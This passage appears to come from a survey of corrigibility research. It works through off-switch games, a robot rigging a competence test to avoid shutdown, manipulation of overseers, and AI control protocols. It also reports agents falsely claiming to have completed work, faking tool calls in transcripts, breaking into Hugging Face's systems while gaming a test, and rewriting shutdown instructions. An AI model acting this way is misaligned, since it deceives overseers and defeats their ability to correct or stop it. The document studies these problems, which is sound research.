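None of the incentives that Emmons and colleagues describe explains the false claims. The agent has private information, but it is already writing H a message and could admit the gap in one sentence. Failing to mention the gap might be brevity, but a robot that shared H's goal would have no reason to claim it had read an unopened file when she needs to know what remains unchecked in the review.

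Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. A grader who can't check the work may score an honest partial report below a false claim of completeness, so the agent loses reward by admitting a gap. They didn't test this, but they cite OpenAI's 2025 explanation that its o3 model made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change and still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

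Smyth and colleagues also offer a less sinister explanation. If the work always took little effort during training, a model would always have done what it reported, so training would not have taught it the difference between finishing a job and saying it had finished.

The rates apply to demanding jobs that the researchers designed to bring the behaviour out, and another language model judged the reports. They don't show how often agents overclaim in everyday use, though field data suggest that some do. Tang and colleagues (2026), whom Smyth and colleagues cite, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

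When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the job to other agents, the models more often touched every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers recommend comparing each report with trustworthy evidence of what the agent did.

An agent may be able to interfere with that evidence too. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test of their hacking skills. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's actions.

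## Waiting for the human as a message

H can limit the damage from a misleading report if R still needs her approval before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to wait for that approval. In their game R is considering a single action, which is worth U to both players. H knows U, while R has only a probability distribution over its possible values. R moves first and has three options:

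- act at once without consulting H, for example by disabling the off switch, which pays U;
- switch itself off, which pays 0;
- wait, which means telling H what it intends and letting her either allow the action (U) or switch R off (0).

A rational H allows the action when U is positive and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore pays E[max(U, 0)] on average, while the best R can do without her is max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

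E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is +3 or −1 with equal chance. Acting at once yields 1 on average and switching off yields 0. If R waits, H allows the +3 and stops the −1, for an average of 1.5, so waiting adds 0.5. This gain can't be negative, because H only turns losses into 0. It is positive whenever R thinks U could have either sign, and it shrinks as R becomes more certain. If R were 90% sure of the +3, waiting would add only 0.1.

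All of this depends on R treating H's decision as evidence about U. If the switch went off at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, and R would do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself.

### A human who presses the wrong button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let H make mistakes. In the example, a Boltzmann-rational H with β = 1 allows the +3 with probability 0.95 and the −1 with probability 0.27. Waiting then has an expected value of 1.29, still more than the 1 from acting at once. When β is below about 0.45, her mistakes lose more value than her corrections save, and R does better by acting without waiting for her. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so an off switch would make the trip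 more dangerous.

When R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override).

The slope is how fast the probability that H allows the action rises with U. An override is any decision by H that differs from what R would have done alone. The first term grows with R's uncertainty and with how closely H's decisions follow the true value. The second term is what R would lose on average if overrides happened at random.

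Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the pair's payoff is highest when R is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. If a designer makes R more uncertain so that it asks more often, the payoff falls because R has a worse idea of what to propose. The loss is steeper when R has more actions to choose from.

These results assume that H and R receive the same payoff, that H knows U, that answering doesn't lower H's payoff and that they play only once. If answering lowers H's payoff by more than 0.5 in the example, R should act at once. The off switch is also R's only source of information about U in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an R with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

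### When R knows something too

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) keep the shared payoff and the single round, and R can still consult H without penalty, but each player sees only part of the state. H's part includes her own preferences. Garber and colleagues found that R may then have a reason to bypass H even if she never makes a mistake.

In their File Deletion Game, H wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and R has obtained code that works only on one of them. H knows the version, R knows which kind of code it has, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code pays:

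| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If R always waits, H refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

If R runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, H refuses modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The pair then earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which H would refuse if R always waited, because it might be modern. R also runs legacy code on version 2.0, where it fails, but H would have allowed that anyway.

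Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of implicit communication. If H knows R's policy, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. If R always asks, she learns nothing from a request, so R can send this message only if it sometimes doesn't ask.

In the File Deletion Game, H would give the same answers without making this inference, but the inference helps in another of the paper's games. In effect, H and R each see their own coin, and the action pays 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If R always waits, the action is worth ½ on average to H whatever she sees, so she always allows it. If R instead acts at once on heads and waits on tails, H knows that a request means R's coin shows tails. She then allows the action only if her own coin shows heads, and the average payoff rises from ½ to ¾.

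R could instead act on tails and wait on heads, so this is another case of two conventions with the same value. If R waits on tails while H takes a request to mean heads, the pair earns 0 on average, less than if she had drawn no conclusion from the request.

### If one player knows everything the other knows

Deciding when R should ask is simpler if one player knows everything the other knows. If R knows nothing that H doesn't, there is an optimal policy pair in which R always waits. This holds even if H doesn't know the whole state, and the original off-switch game is a special case. If H knows nothing that R doesn't, there is an optimal policy pair in which R never waits. In the File Deletion Game, an R that could also see the version number would run the code exactly when it works, and the players would earn 2.

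The condition for never waiting is strict, because R would have to know H's preferences as well as the facts. A robot with far better sensors than H but some doubt about what she wants falls between these two cases, where the results are less orderly.

### Better information and less waiting

It seems natural that R should wait more often when H knows more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample, a File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions and two kinds of code:

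| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose H sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for R always to wait and for H to allow the code only on version 2.0, which pays 6/6 = 1. Now suppose she sees the whole number. The best plan is for R to run code A at once and wait only with code B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and allows on the other two. The payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives the payoff of the first plan as 2/3, but its own table gives 1.)

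When H sees the whole version number, she can allow code on version 1.1 to get the +3. If R always waited, she would also allow code A there and lose 2, so running code A without asking adds no loss on version 1.1. On version 1.0, it gains the 1 that H would have given up to avoid the −5. When H saw only the first digit, she refused on both versions, so running code A without asking would have gained 1 on version 1.0 and lost 2 on version 1.1.

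Taking information away from R can also make it wait less. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant works for a novice or an expert, with equal probability, and its attempt to fix everything may introduce new bugs:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart waits when there are few or some bugs and acts at once when there are many, which earns a payoff of 11/6. An assistant that can only tell "few" from "more than a few" waits when there are few and otherwise acts at once, which earns 10/6. It can't tell some bugs, when an expert should stop it, from many, when she shouldn't, and stopping it in both cases would lose more payoff than it gained. Limiting what an assistant can see in the hope that it will ask more could therefore make it ask less.

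In each of these games, extra information never lowers the payoff of the best policy pair. It lets the players take the action in a new set of cases, which may require R to wait more or less often than before.

### Adding a few words

R may act alone because it can't tell H what it has seen. If R has enough messages to report everything it has seen, H then knows all that R knows, and R can always wait. If H can report everything she has seen to R, R never needs to wait. When R can send some messages but too few to report everything, it may wait less often than if it could send none.

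Garber and colleagues prove this with an example in which R sees one of three signs, X, Y or Z, and H sees one of four equally likely signs. Suppose X and Y each have probability 1% and Z has probability 98%. The table multiplies each payoff by the probability of R's sign to keep the numbers readable. The average payoff is therefore the sum of the entries for which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

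| | R sees X | R sees Y | R sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| H sees 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| H sees 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| H sees 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| H sees 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If R can't send any message, its best policy is always to wait. H then allows the action only when she sees 4, and the payoff is 7.5. If R can send one of two messages, it does best to use them for X and Y and to act at once on Z, because two messages can't distinguish three signs and R loses little by acting alone on Z. It then waits in only 2% of cases, and the payoff is 9.9. With a third message, R can name every sign, so it always waits again and the payoff is 10.4.

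The paper has 1 where the table has 1.5, so its example doesn't quite work. With 1, an R with two messages could earn just as much by always waiting, using one message for X and the other for both Y and Z. Any number between 1 and 2 removes the tie, so the claim is still sound.

Messages from H can also affect how often R waits. In another of the paper's games, H can send R one of two messages before R decides. R then waits in 40% of cases and the pair earns a payoff of 1.3. Without these messages, R waits in only 20% of cases and the payoff falls to 1.

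### A human who doesn't ask why R is waiting

All these policy pairs depend on H knowing R's policy, and some also require her to interpret its requests correctly. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a simpler H, much like the naive human of the previous section, who decides from her own observations alone and ignores the fact that R chose to ask. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other. They also prove that finding an optimal pair is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large game quickly, whereas the simpler H's policy and R's best reply to it are easy to compute.

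R still bypasses her. In the File Deletion Game and in the examples where giving H better information or R worse information led to less waiting, she gives the same answers as an H who understands R's policy, so R's best policy doesn't change either. R's incentive to act alone in these games comes from what H doesn't know about the code or the bugs and doesn't depend on her inferring anything from the request.

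What she loses is the guarantee that knowing more can't hurt. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, which R can't see, and two equally likely kinds of code, which H can't see:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If H can recognise each situation, she allows the code only in situation 1, since in situation 2 it is worth −½ on average. R always waits, and the pair earns ⅓. If she can recognise only situation 3, she allows the code in the other two, where it is worth ¼ on average. R then waits with code A and switches itself off with code B, and the pair earns ½. The pair would also earn ½ when H can recognise each situation if she understood that R waits only with code A, because she would then allow the code in situation 2. When H does not make this inference, R has another reason to interfere with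 her observations.

### Whether it matters that R doesn't wait

Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care when R bypasses H, even though in all these games R only does so when it raises their shared payoff. First, it is useful to know when a system will avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff in the model may not capture everything H cares about. Payoff functions can't express some kinds of preference. If H has such preferences, a policy that maximises the payoff may be worse for her than one that waits.

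Their second answer is stronger, and the File Deletion Game can illustrate it. Suppose that a failed deletion on version 2.0 really gives H a payoff of −10, because it leaves her records in a mess, but the payoff function assigns it −1. The R that runs legacy code at once then gives her (3 − 10 + 5)/4 = −0.5. If R always waited, she would refuse on both versions, since she knows her own preferences, and get 0. The model already allows R to be unsure of H's preferences, so this danger comes from preferences that R has left out altogether. A designer who suspects that there are some has a reason to accept a lower modelled payoff for an R that waits.

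Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that the effects are possible, and they leave open how often such conflicts arise in the real world. Systems that don't find the best policy may also behave differently.

### When the human sends the first message

In the off-switch game, R starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which R acquires that belief. The paper partly responds to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017), which recast the problem as a game with incomplete information. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in that game tries to minimise her own payoff, and that the robot never learns what she prefers.

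In their version, H first sends R a list of choices. In the example she is choosing how much butter to put in a risotto, and she might report that she likes 6.5 units better than 3.5 and 7 better than 5. R fits a Gaussian process to the list, a statistical model that gives both an estimate of how much she likes each amount and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. R then compares a new recipe with her usual one and can make the new one, do nothing or leave the decision to her. Whether it should defer depends on both players:

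| | R is certain of H's preferences | R is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| H is rational | Deferring ties with R's best alternative | Deferring is best |
| H makes errors | Deferring is never best | It depends on how large her errors are compared with R's doubt |

This agrees with the original game. The result changes if H's payoff falls each time she sends a comparison or answers R's question. She has already sent the list when R decides whether to defer, so only the loss from answering affects that decision. An R that is certain of her preferences then never defers, even if she is rational, because her answer lowers her payoff and gives R no information. An uncertain R defers only if the value of waiting exceeds the loss.

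Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an H who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise R for messages. But the penalty may reflect her own time, which she still loses if R isn't penalised. In the example with +3 and −1, suppose answering lowers her utility by 0.8 but R believes it doesn't lower it at all. R then asks, and she ends up with 0.7 instead of the 1 she would have had if R had acted at once. Losing 0.3 to keep the decision may be worth it if she suspects that R's belief about U is wrong.

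They also state that honesty is always H's best policy in an assistance game, because R is trying to maximise her payoff. This is plausible when she is rational and answering doesn't reduce her payoff, since R will leave the final decision to her whatever it has learned from her list. But it fails in the office supplies example, where an H who slightly preferred staples did better by making one of each item.

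In 1,000 simulations, H sent R 30 comparisons with some errors, and R estimated her preferences in one of four ways. Three of the methods tracked uncertainty and led to similar decisions. The fourth produced only a single best estimate, and the R that used it never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues take this as a warning against building assistants on neural networks that give only point predictions. This result follows directly from the theorem, since H made errors and an R without any measure of doubt behaves as if it were certain. But it does show that a standard shortcut in machine learning is enough to make R stop consulting H, even without a hostile goal or a false belief about her character.

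### Forced choices and an order to stop

In a longer paper later that year, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider how developers collect such comparisons. People who rate pairs of answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if each answer is better in some way and they can't rank them. If they see the same pair again, they may pick the other answer. R treats the reversal as an error, and it has less reason to defer to someone who makes errors. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and teaching R to represent more than one scale of value.

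An R that chooses proposals to maximise the chance of H's approval has no reason to look for her best option. If it knows her preferences and she is rational, it may propose anything slightly better than what she has. Benavoli and colleagues call this the "corporate" strategy, because it leads to many rounds of small improvements, which would profit companies that charge for each use of an assistant.

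For shutdown, they suggest giving H's instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task, however large, can outweigh an order to stop. This would settle what R does after H gives the order, but it doesn't give R a reason to ask. In the File Deletion Game, R runs the legacy code before H has had a chance to object.

### A request that means danger

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) presents the most recent of these models and returns to the question of what H should conclude from a request. In this model, the robot knows how good its proposal is, and H knows her own preferences. The model builds on the earlier Oversight Game, in which the robot either acts or asks and H either trusts it or steps in.

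In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast, long reach for an item on a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this from the floor. The reach is worth 430 to her on a sound rack and −840 on a damaged one, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. She therefore expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100.

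If she treats a request as routine, she will approve it. The robot can foresee this, so it skips the request to save the 100, makes the reach and brings down the stack. If both of them understand that it asks only about damaged racks, she stops it whenever it asks, and her average payoff rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. The robot doesn't know whether its operator has these preferences, but Tong calculates that asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above about 12%.

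Part of the harm arises because the robot can't decline to act in this model. In the off-switch game, the robot could switch itself off, which would be better for this operator than a request with a penalty of 100. Asking is still useful if other operators would want the reach to go ahead despite the risk.

An operator who has just started work may not know that a request means danger. In Tong's analysis of repeated rounds, she can find out by learning about the robot's proposals, either from what happens when it acts or from the requests themselves. In the model, she decides whether to be ready to step in before she sees whether the robot has made a request, so an unexpected request can change her response only from the next round on, when the first stack may already have fallen.

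## Influencing a later shutdown decision

A robot that waits for approval leaves the decision to H, but its earlier behaviour may already have determined what she decides. In the simplest case, R does something while H watches, and then she either lets it run or switches it off. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The robot R is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Letting a competent R run is worth 4 to the human H, letting an incompetent one run is worth −6, and switching it off is worth 0. Without evidence of R's competence, letting R run is worth −1 on average, so H switches it off. R can first take a test, such as loading a dishwasher in front of her.

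| Test | H's belief after a pass that R is competent | Chance that H lets R run | H's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0 | 0 |
| Honest test, which only a competent R passes | 100% | 1/2 | 2 |
| An incompetent R passes two times in three, and H knows this | 60% | 5/6 | 0 |
| Every R passes, but H thinks the test is honest | 100% (should be 50%) | 1 | −1 |

The third row shows what a robot would choose if it wanted to keep running regardless of the value to H. Suppose an incompetent R passes with probability q, perhaps because it picks the easy plates. H's belief that R is competent after a pass is then 1/(1 + q). She lets R run if this belief is at least 0.6, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6, so R can raise q to 2/3 and still be allowed to run after a pass. At exactly 0.6 she is indifferent, and the table assumes that she lets it run. At q = 2/3, competent robots add 2 to her expected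 payoff and incompetent ones subtract 2, so she does no better than if she had never watched the test, even though she knows R's policy and her beliefs are calibrated.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The persuader commits to a rule for what evidence the other person will see, and the other person knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from the evidence. Her belief must average out to the prior, as it does here: 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0 = 0.5. R can't make her more confident on average, so it chooses a rule that brings her belief to 60% as often as possible.

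Without a prior commitment, an incompetent R would pass the test whenever it could. H would expect this, learn nothing from a pass, and switch off every R. A robot that wants to run therefore does better if its designers limit how often it can cheat, provided H can verify the limit. If H simply trusts the test, R does best to pass every time, and H loses 1 on average.

An R that shares H's payoff would choose the honest test, because no test can give her more than 2.

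### How a robot meant to help could rig the test

Such an R would have to believe that H is better off running an incompetent robot than switching it off. Underestimating the harm is not enough. If R thinks running an incompetent robot is worth −1 to her instead of −6, it still takes the honest test, since switching the robot off is worth 0. But if a programmer has dropped a minus sign, R values the same outcome at +6. It then calculates that the honest test is worth 2, the test that an incompetent R passes two times in three is worth 4, and passing every time is worth 5 if H doesn't notice. R would rig the test because its formula counts this as helping her.

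Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a sign error can make a robot ignore orders. In the example, R chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. H knows θ and tells R what to do. In 10% of cases R has the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ, and doesn't know that it might be wrong. This faulty R always takes the risky action, whatever H orders, because its formula rates that action higher for both values of θ. In 5% of cases R is faulty and θ is 1, so H gets −50. Her average payoff is −1.05 even if she gives perfect orders.

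Carey then gave H the chance to order a shutdown before the harm occurs. A faulty R ignores that order too, for the same reason. If the designers hard-wire R to obey it, H can order the safe action first and then shut down any robot that took the other action, which earns her 0.9 on average. But if R can take a route on which the order never reaches it, a faulty R takes that route and H loses again. A rigged test has the same effect, because H has no reason to order a shutdown even though the order would reach R and R would obey it.

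Carey uses a sign error because it is easy to analyse, and notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose R has the payoffs right but distrusts the test, and still thinks it is 80% likely to be competent after failing. It values running at 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so it hides the failure, and H sees a pass whether or not R is right about the test. If R is right, hiding the result helps H, much as filtering the list of software versions did in the example of Emmons and colleagues. If R is wrong, H is running a robot she should have switched off.

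Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a robot that manipulates H because it is too sure how she will react. She wants one of three options and tells R which, and R shares her payoff. If R manipulates her, her answer shifts one place along the list. An R that expects this shift can manipulate her, correct for it, and earn more than the 2/3 it would earn by asking honestly and doing as she says. If her answers shift the other way, R's correction always picks a wrong option and the average payoff is −2/3, worse than the 0 she would get by switching R off. (The text describes the second kind of person as immune to manipulation, but the policy it gives for her only makes sense if her answers shift by two places.) The honest policy earns 2/3 with either person, so manipulating her lowers her payoff if R's model of her is wrong.

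*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a more general result about agents that maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Switching off earns 0 for ever, while some states that people consider catastrophic still have a positive reward in the agent's formula. An agent that knows it is in such a state won't switch itself off, because continuing for one more step and then switching off earns more than switching off now. The same is true at the next step if the agent is still in such a state.

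### When H has little left to teach

In the off-switch game, R waits because it can learn something about the value of its plan from H's decision. Once R can learn nothing new from her decisions, it no longer has this reason to wait. Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. R has updated on all the evidence that H can provide and acts on its own estimate from then on.

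This can happen even when R is uncertain about H's values, because R has no reason to wait for H's answer if it expects that answer to be random. Designers therefore can't secure deference just by keeping R uncertain. R must also believe that H's answer would reduce its uncertainty.

If R's final estimate is right, ignoring H does her no harm. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, an R in an assistance game shuts down whenever H would be right to want it. This holds if R knows her values and everything she has observed, R controls whether it shuts down, and H never asks for a shutdown when letting R run would be better. In the dishwasher example, an incompetent R that met these conditions would switch itself off without a test. But an R that wrongly thinks it knows H's values may ignore the same order as an R that does know them. The mistaken R may even have predicted her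 objection and attributed it to an error in her judgement.

Waiting can also do more harm than good. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing this limit of the off-switch game. If watching the dishwasher test reduced H's payoff by more than 2, an R that shared her payoff would skip the test.

With more than one robot, each robot's estimate of H's reliability affects what they do together. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two robots that can each act or ask H to choose for them. In one game, the robots share H's payoff but aren't sure which of two resources each should process. If they think the two possibilities are equally likely, the payoffs in the paper imply that each asks only if it believes H chooses correctly more than two thirds of the time. In another game, where the robots may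 also have conflicting interests, a robot in some cases asks for supervision more often as H becomes less reliable, which the researchers call counterintuitive. A robot's willingness to ask therefore isn't always a sign that it values the answer.

### Does H end up with a false belief?

Checking whether H ends up believing something false is not enough to tell informing from manipulating. It detects manipulation when every R passes a test that H thinks is honest, but not when an incompetent R passes two times in three, because H then correctly believes that a robot that passed is 60% likely to be competent.

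The definition of observation interference covers both. Someone who knew the honest result could reproduce the rigged one by changing two-thirds of failures into passes, but nobody could recover the honest result from the rigged one. H therefore learns less than she could have, even though she knows R's policy. The definition depends only on information, not on whether R was trying to keep her from pressing the switch.

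Carey and Everitt start from the decision that H has to make. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** R shuts down whenever H requests it, including in situations where she wouldn't normally do so.
- **Vigilance:** H requests a shutdown whenever, given what she has observed, letting R run is worth less on average than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting R down leaves H with an average payoff of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

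A policy that meets all three conditions never gives H a negative average payoff. The vigilance condition is evaluated using R's actual policy, even if H is wrong about that policy. If every R passes the test, letting a robot run after a pass is worth −1 to H. An H who trusts the test still doesn't request a shutdown, so R's policy violates the vigilance condition.

The two-in-three test meets all three conditions. After a pass, letting R run is worth exactly 0, and vigilance requires a shutdown only if running is worth less than that. H gets 0, the minimum the theorem guarantees, whereas an honest test would have given her 2. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows some manipulation if R makes up for it, and give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. In the dishwasher example, the work of the competent robots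 makes up for the damage done by the incompetent ones.

Only the caution condition prevents R from avoiding shutdown by making itself hard to do without. Suppose R skips the test and dismantles H's old dishwasher, so that switching R off is now worth −3 to her. Letting R run is still worth −1, so H keeps it on, which is consistent with perfect vigilance.

Carey and Everitt also consider a property that Turner (2020) called non-obstruction, under which H would do at least as well with R as without it even if her values were different. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction for all changes that don't make H less vigilant. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks, which happens to be right. If she came to care only about being obeyed, she would get −1 from the chatbot,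 compared with 0 from shutting it down.

In the dishwasher example, H keeps this kind of control even under the two-in-three test. If her loss from an incompetent R rose from 6 to 8, a robot that passed the test would be worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8 to her, so she would switch it off and R would obey.

The conditions are hard to use in practice because vigilance and caution both depend on H's true payoffs. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who could write those payoffs down could have R maximise them and would hardly need H's instructions. They propose approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training R to explain its consequences. The conditions also require H to be vigilant with probability 1, which no real supervisor can guarantee.

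### Taking away the reason to influence H

Other proposals concern R's incentives. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues propose that a robot should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, but no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

An R that shares H's payoff does not satisfy a literal rule against causing or preventing the button press. An incompetent R that knows it is incompetent prefers to be switched off, since 0 is better than −6, and a competent R prefers to run. The honest test is valuable only because it changes H's decision, and an incompetent R that lets her see it fail causes her to press the button. The rule would therefore forbid the honest test along with the rigged ones.

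This conflict is hard to avoid. Benavoli and colleagues describe a proof by Thornley that a robot that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. He also proved that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues' remedy, giving lexical priority to an order to stop, doesn't help because R can obey every order it receives while manipulating the test.

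Some existing language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism directly, without having to change a person's beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues report an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models had a series of tasks to complete and learned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to take precedence over user messages.

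Utility indifference removes the preference by compensating R for a shutdown with the reward it would have expected from continuing. Carey shows that this is fragile in his game. If the compensation matches what R expects once it has reached the point where H can stop it, R will still avoid that point for the smallest gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. Carey and Everitt add an example in which an indifferent R always obeys but still manipulates H, because it plans its first move as if she will never ask for a shutdown. H ends up with −1/4, compared with 0 if she had shut R down.

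*Path-specific objectives* are a more general version of the same idea. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately changing it, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method scores each action by its effect on the reward, calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour, so R gets no reward for changing it.

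Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person were still on the path, the robot goes the long way. But it still responds to where the person actually is. When they made the robot act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

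In the dishwasher test, a designer could treat H's belief about R's competence as delicate and score R as if she had seen no test. Every test then gets the same score, so R has no reason either to rig the test or to take it honestly. If the test takes any effort, R skips it, H switches R off, and she gets 0 instead of 2. Making the honest test the default doesn't help, because R gets the same score whether or not it carries the test out. The method stops R from misleading H by removing its reward for informing her, which is also its reason to teach in an assistance game.

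Farquhar and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive isn't enough if the delicate part changes easily by accident. They tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, whose users gradually become more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift. H's belief about R is probably just as easy to change by accident, since she draws conclusions from whatever it does. If R always starts with the easy plates because they are nearest, it will look competent even without an incentive to look competent.

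### Acting or asking at every step

In the examples so far, H decides once. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a longer interaction with an AI whose underlying behaviour is already fixed. At each step the AI has a proposed action and either plays it or asks H, while H simultaneously chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. H can replace the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and she oversees, so she cannot stop an action the AI plays. They deliberately rule out forced overrides to study when an AI would choose to submit to oversight.

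Their main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in some state. If the switch doesn't make the AI worse off, then it doesn't make H worse off either. This holds under two conditions:

1. The game is a Markov potential game. Each player's value is then the sum of a potential Φ that both share and a private term that the player's own policy can't affect.
2. H's private term doesn't fall when the AI stops asking, so she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

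The AI can't change its own private term, so if it doesn't lose by playing, Φ hasn't fallen. H's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her private term. Neither change is negative, so H doesn't lose either.

The dishwasher example shows how restrictive the first condition is. Suppose R earns 1 whenever it runs and H's oversight reveals whether it is competent. If R plays, R gets 1 and H gets −1. If R asks and H oversees, R gets ½ on average and H gets 2. By switching from asking to playing, R gains ½ and H loses 3, the outcome the theorem excludes. The theorem does not apply because this is not a potential game. When R asks, H gains 3 by overseeing instead of trusting, so the potential Φ would have to be 3 higher when R asks and H oversees than in the other three cases, and R would have to lose 3 by switching to playing. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that wants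 to run for its own sake.

Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as a specification for designers and don't claim that they hold naturally. The easiest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward. The reward they use subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action, a small one each time the AI asks and another each time H oversees. Designers have to say which actions are unsafe, but they don't need to know the AI's original reward. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, then the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the oversight burden by changing its own policy without allowing unsafe actions.

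They also bound the reward lost to safety. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the AI's own choice, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 per correction allows a total loss of 10. The guarantee weakens in a similar way if the players' rewards differ. If each reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ, an AI that gains by playing may leave H worse off by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 for κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

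Overman and Bayati tested the approach on a grid where an AI had learned an efficient route to a goal. They then put lava across the route in three places. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and replaced the AI's move with a random safe one. The two players learned separately from the shared reward. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates at which the AI asked and the overseer oversaw both fell from about half of all steps to 28%.

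A second test used 144 scenarios of AI assistants working with tools such as email and smart locks, in which the user's instructions left out something important. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the AI and the human. On the 30 scenarios that the researchers held back for testing, averaged over ten training runs, the results were:

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
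|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

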